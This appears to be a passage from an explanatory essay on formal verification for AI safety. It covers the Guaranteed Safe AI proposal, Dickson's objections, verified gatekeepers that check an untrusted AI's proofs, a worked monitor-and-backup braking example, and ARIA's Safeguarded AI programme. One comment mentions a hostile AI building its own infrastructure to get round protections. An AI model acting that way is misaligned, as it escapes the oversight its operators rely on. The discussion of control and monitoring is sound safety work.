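The proof assumes that the network receives the correct altitude. If the altimeter can be wrong by up to 20 feet, the proof can easily include that error, but the aircraft may then stay up to 20 feet from its assigned altitude forever. If a second network estimates the altitude from camera images, someone has to bound its error for every runway, cloud and dirty lens. This is the same problem as with the stop sign, because nobody can specify which arrays of pixels show a runway.

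### Guaranteed safe AI

The altitude proof combines equations of motion, a limit on the error and a method of checking the equations against the limit. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same combination for much more powerful systems. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

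Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the world model is out of reach for the threats that matter most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, Dickson writes, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The model would also need starting data. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

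According to Dickson, existing successes cover much less. Engineers used formal tools to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson's last objection is that users cannot tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, let alone a chatbot on a distant server. *TAO* (2025) partly addresses this by letting a user challenge a provider's calculation and narrowing the dispute to a single operation, which others can recompute. Each operation has an error tolerance, so the recomputed result need not match the provider's bit for bit. This check can show that the provider ran the agreed network, but not what effects the answer will have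 in the world.

### Bounds instead of predictions

One reply is that safety rarely requires a full simulation. The ball around the Lorenz attractor and the limit on bromine in a stirred tank can both be established without predicting the system's path. The same reasoning can establish limits on an AI system's physical effects. A heater with a 1-kilowatt element cannot deliver more than 1 kilojoule a second, whatever its controller does.

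This answers Dickson where a physical quantity limits the harm. It doesn't help much with a new virus or a misleading message, because a tiny amount of either can do great damage and no conservation law limits its spread.

Bounds can also be probabilities. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is to sell a drug without them. But drug makers measure theirs in trials on people, so the comparison supports measured failure rates as much as proof. A calculated probability is also only as good as the world model. As with newly certified airliners, most of the risk can come from a small chance that the model is badly wrong, and a tighter proof would not reduce that chance.

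### Narrower domains

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals never required simulating whole bodies. A more modest goal is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, checking an order against it is an ordinary computing problem, and engineers could prove that the checking software is correct. The proof would not establish whether a sequence not on the list is dangerous, and someone would still have to ensure that no order bypasses the software.

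In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the proposals with Tegmark, also describes a narrower aim of protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and AI hardware from attack. Another commenter replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, so protecting ours is only a partial solution. Both points seem right, since secure hardware would remove some routes to harm without making the AI itself safe.

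Tegmark also describes replacing a trained network with a program that people can verify. In a small example, an automated method extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers, and a verification tool proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Users get this guarantee only if they run the code instead of the network. Nobody has extracted such a program from a large language model.

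### Verified gatekeepers

A third reply is to verify the AI's designs and actions instead of the AI itself. Omohundro suggests that an untrusted AI supply a proof with each design or action, and that a small trusted program check the proof before the design is used or the action is taken. Claude's proofs about software libraries already work this way.

Controllers can use a similar pattern, with a monitor and a simple backup. Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and between checks the network could accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared. The car could then cover about 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, after which stopping would take 25.8 metres. The monitor therefore lets the network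 continue only if the gap is more than 27.8 metres, and otherwise switches to the backup, which brakes.

Whatever the network does, the car can still stop after every permitted step, so by induction it never hits the obstacle. The proof covers only the monitor, the backup and the brakes. Its guarantee fails if the sensor measures the gap wrongly or if the road is icy. If ice limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, stopping would take 100 metres.

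Gatekeepers are the strongest of the three replies because they work with networks nobody understands. But a gatekeeper needs a test for danger that a computer can apply and a backup action known to be safe. For a car, braking is usually a safe backup. A chatbot can always refuse to answer, but no formula can identify which answers would mislead someone or help with a weapon.

### ARIA's change of course

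The largest public attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple started the programme. Its original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and demonstrations in physical settings such as energy grids and supply chains.

ARIA cancelled the second part in late 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the mathematical tools.

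Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that countries are less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. ARIA dropped a planned second round of physical applications, but existing projects will finish.

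ARIA's new focus is close to what Dickson thought formal methods could do, but it doesn't settle the argument. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to a failure to model physical systems, and Ammann still lists medical devices, power systems and industrial processes as later goals. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic of the DNA proposals, also favours using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for research on making AI itself safe.
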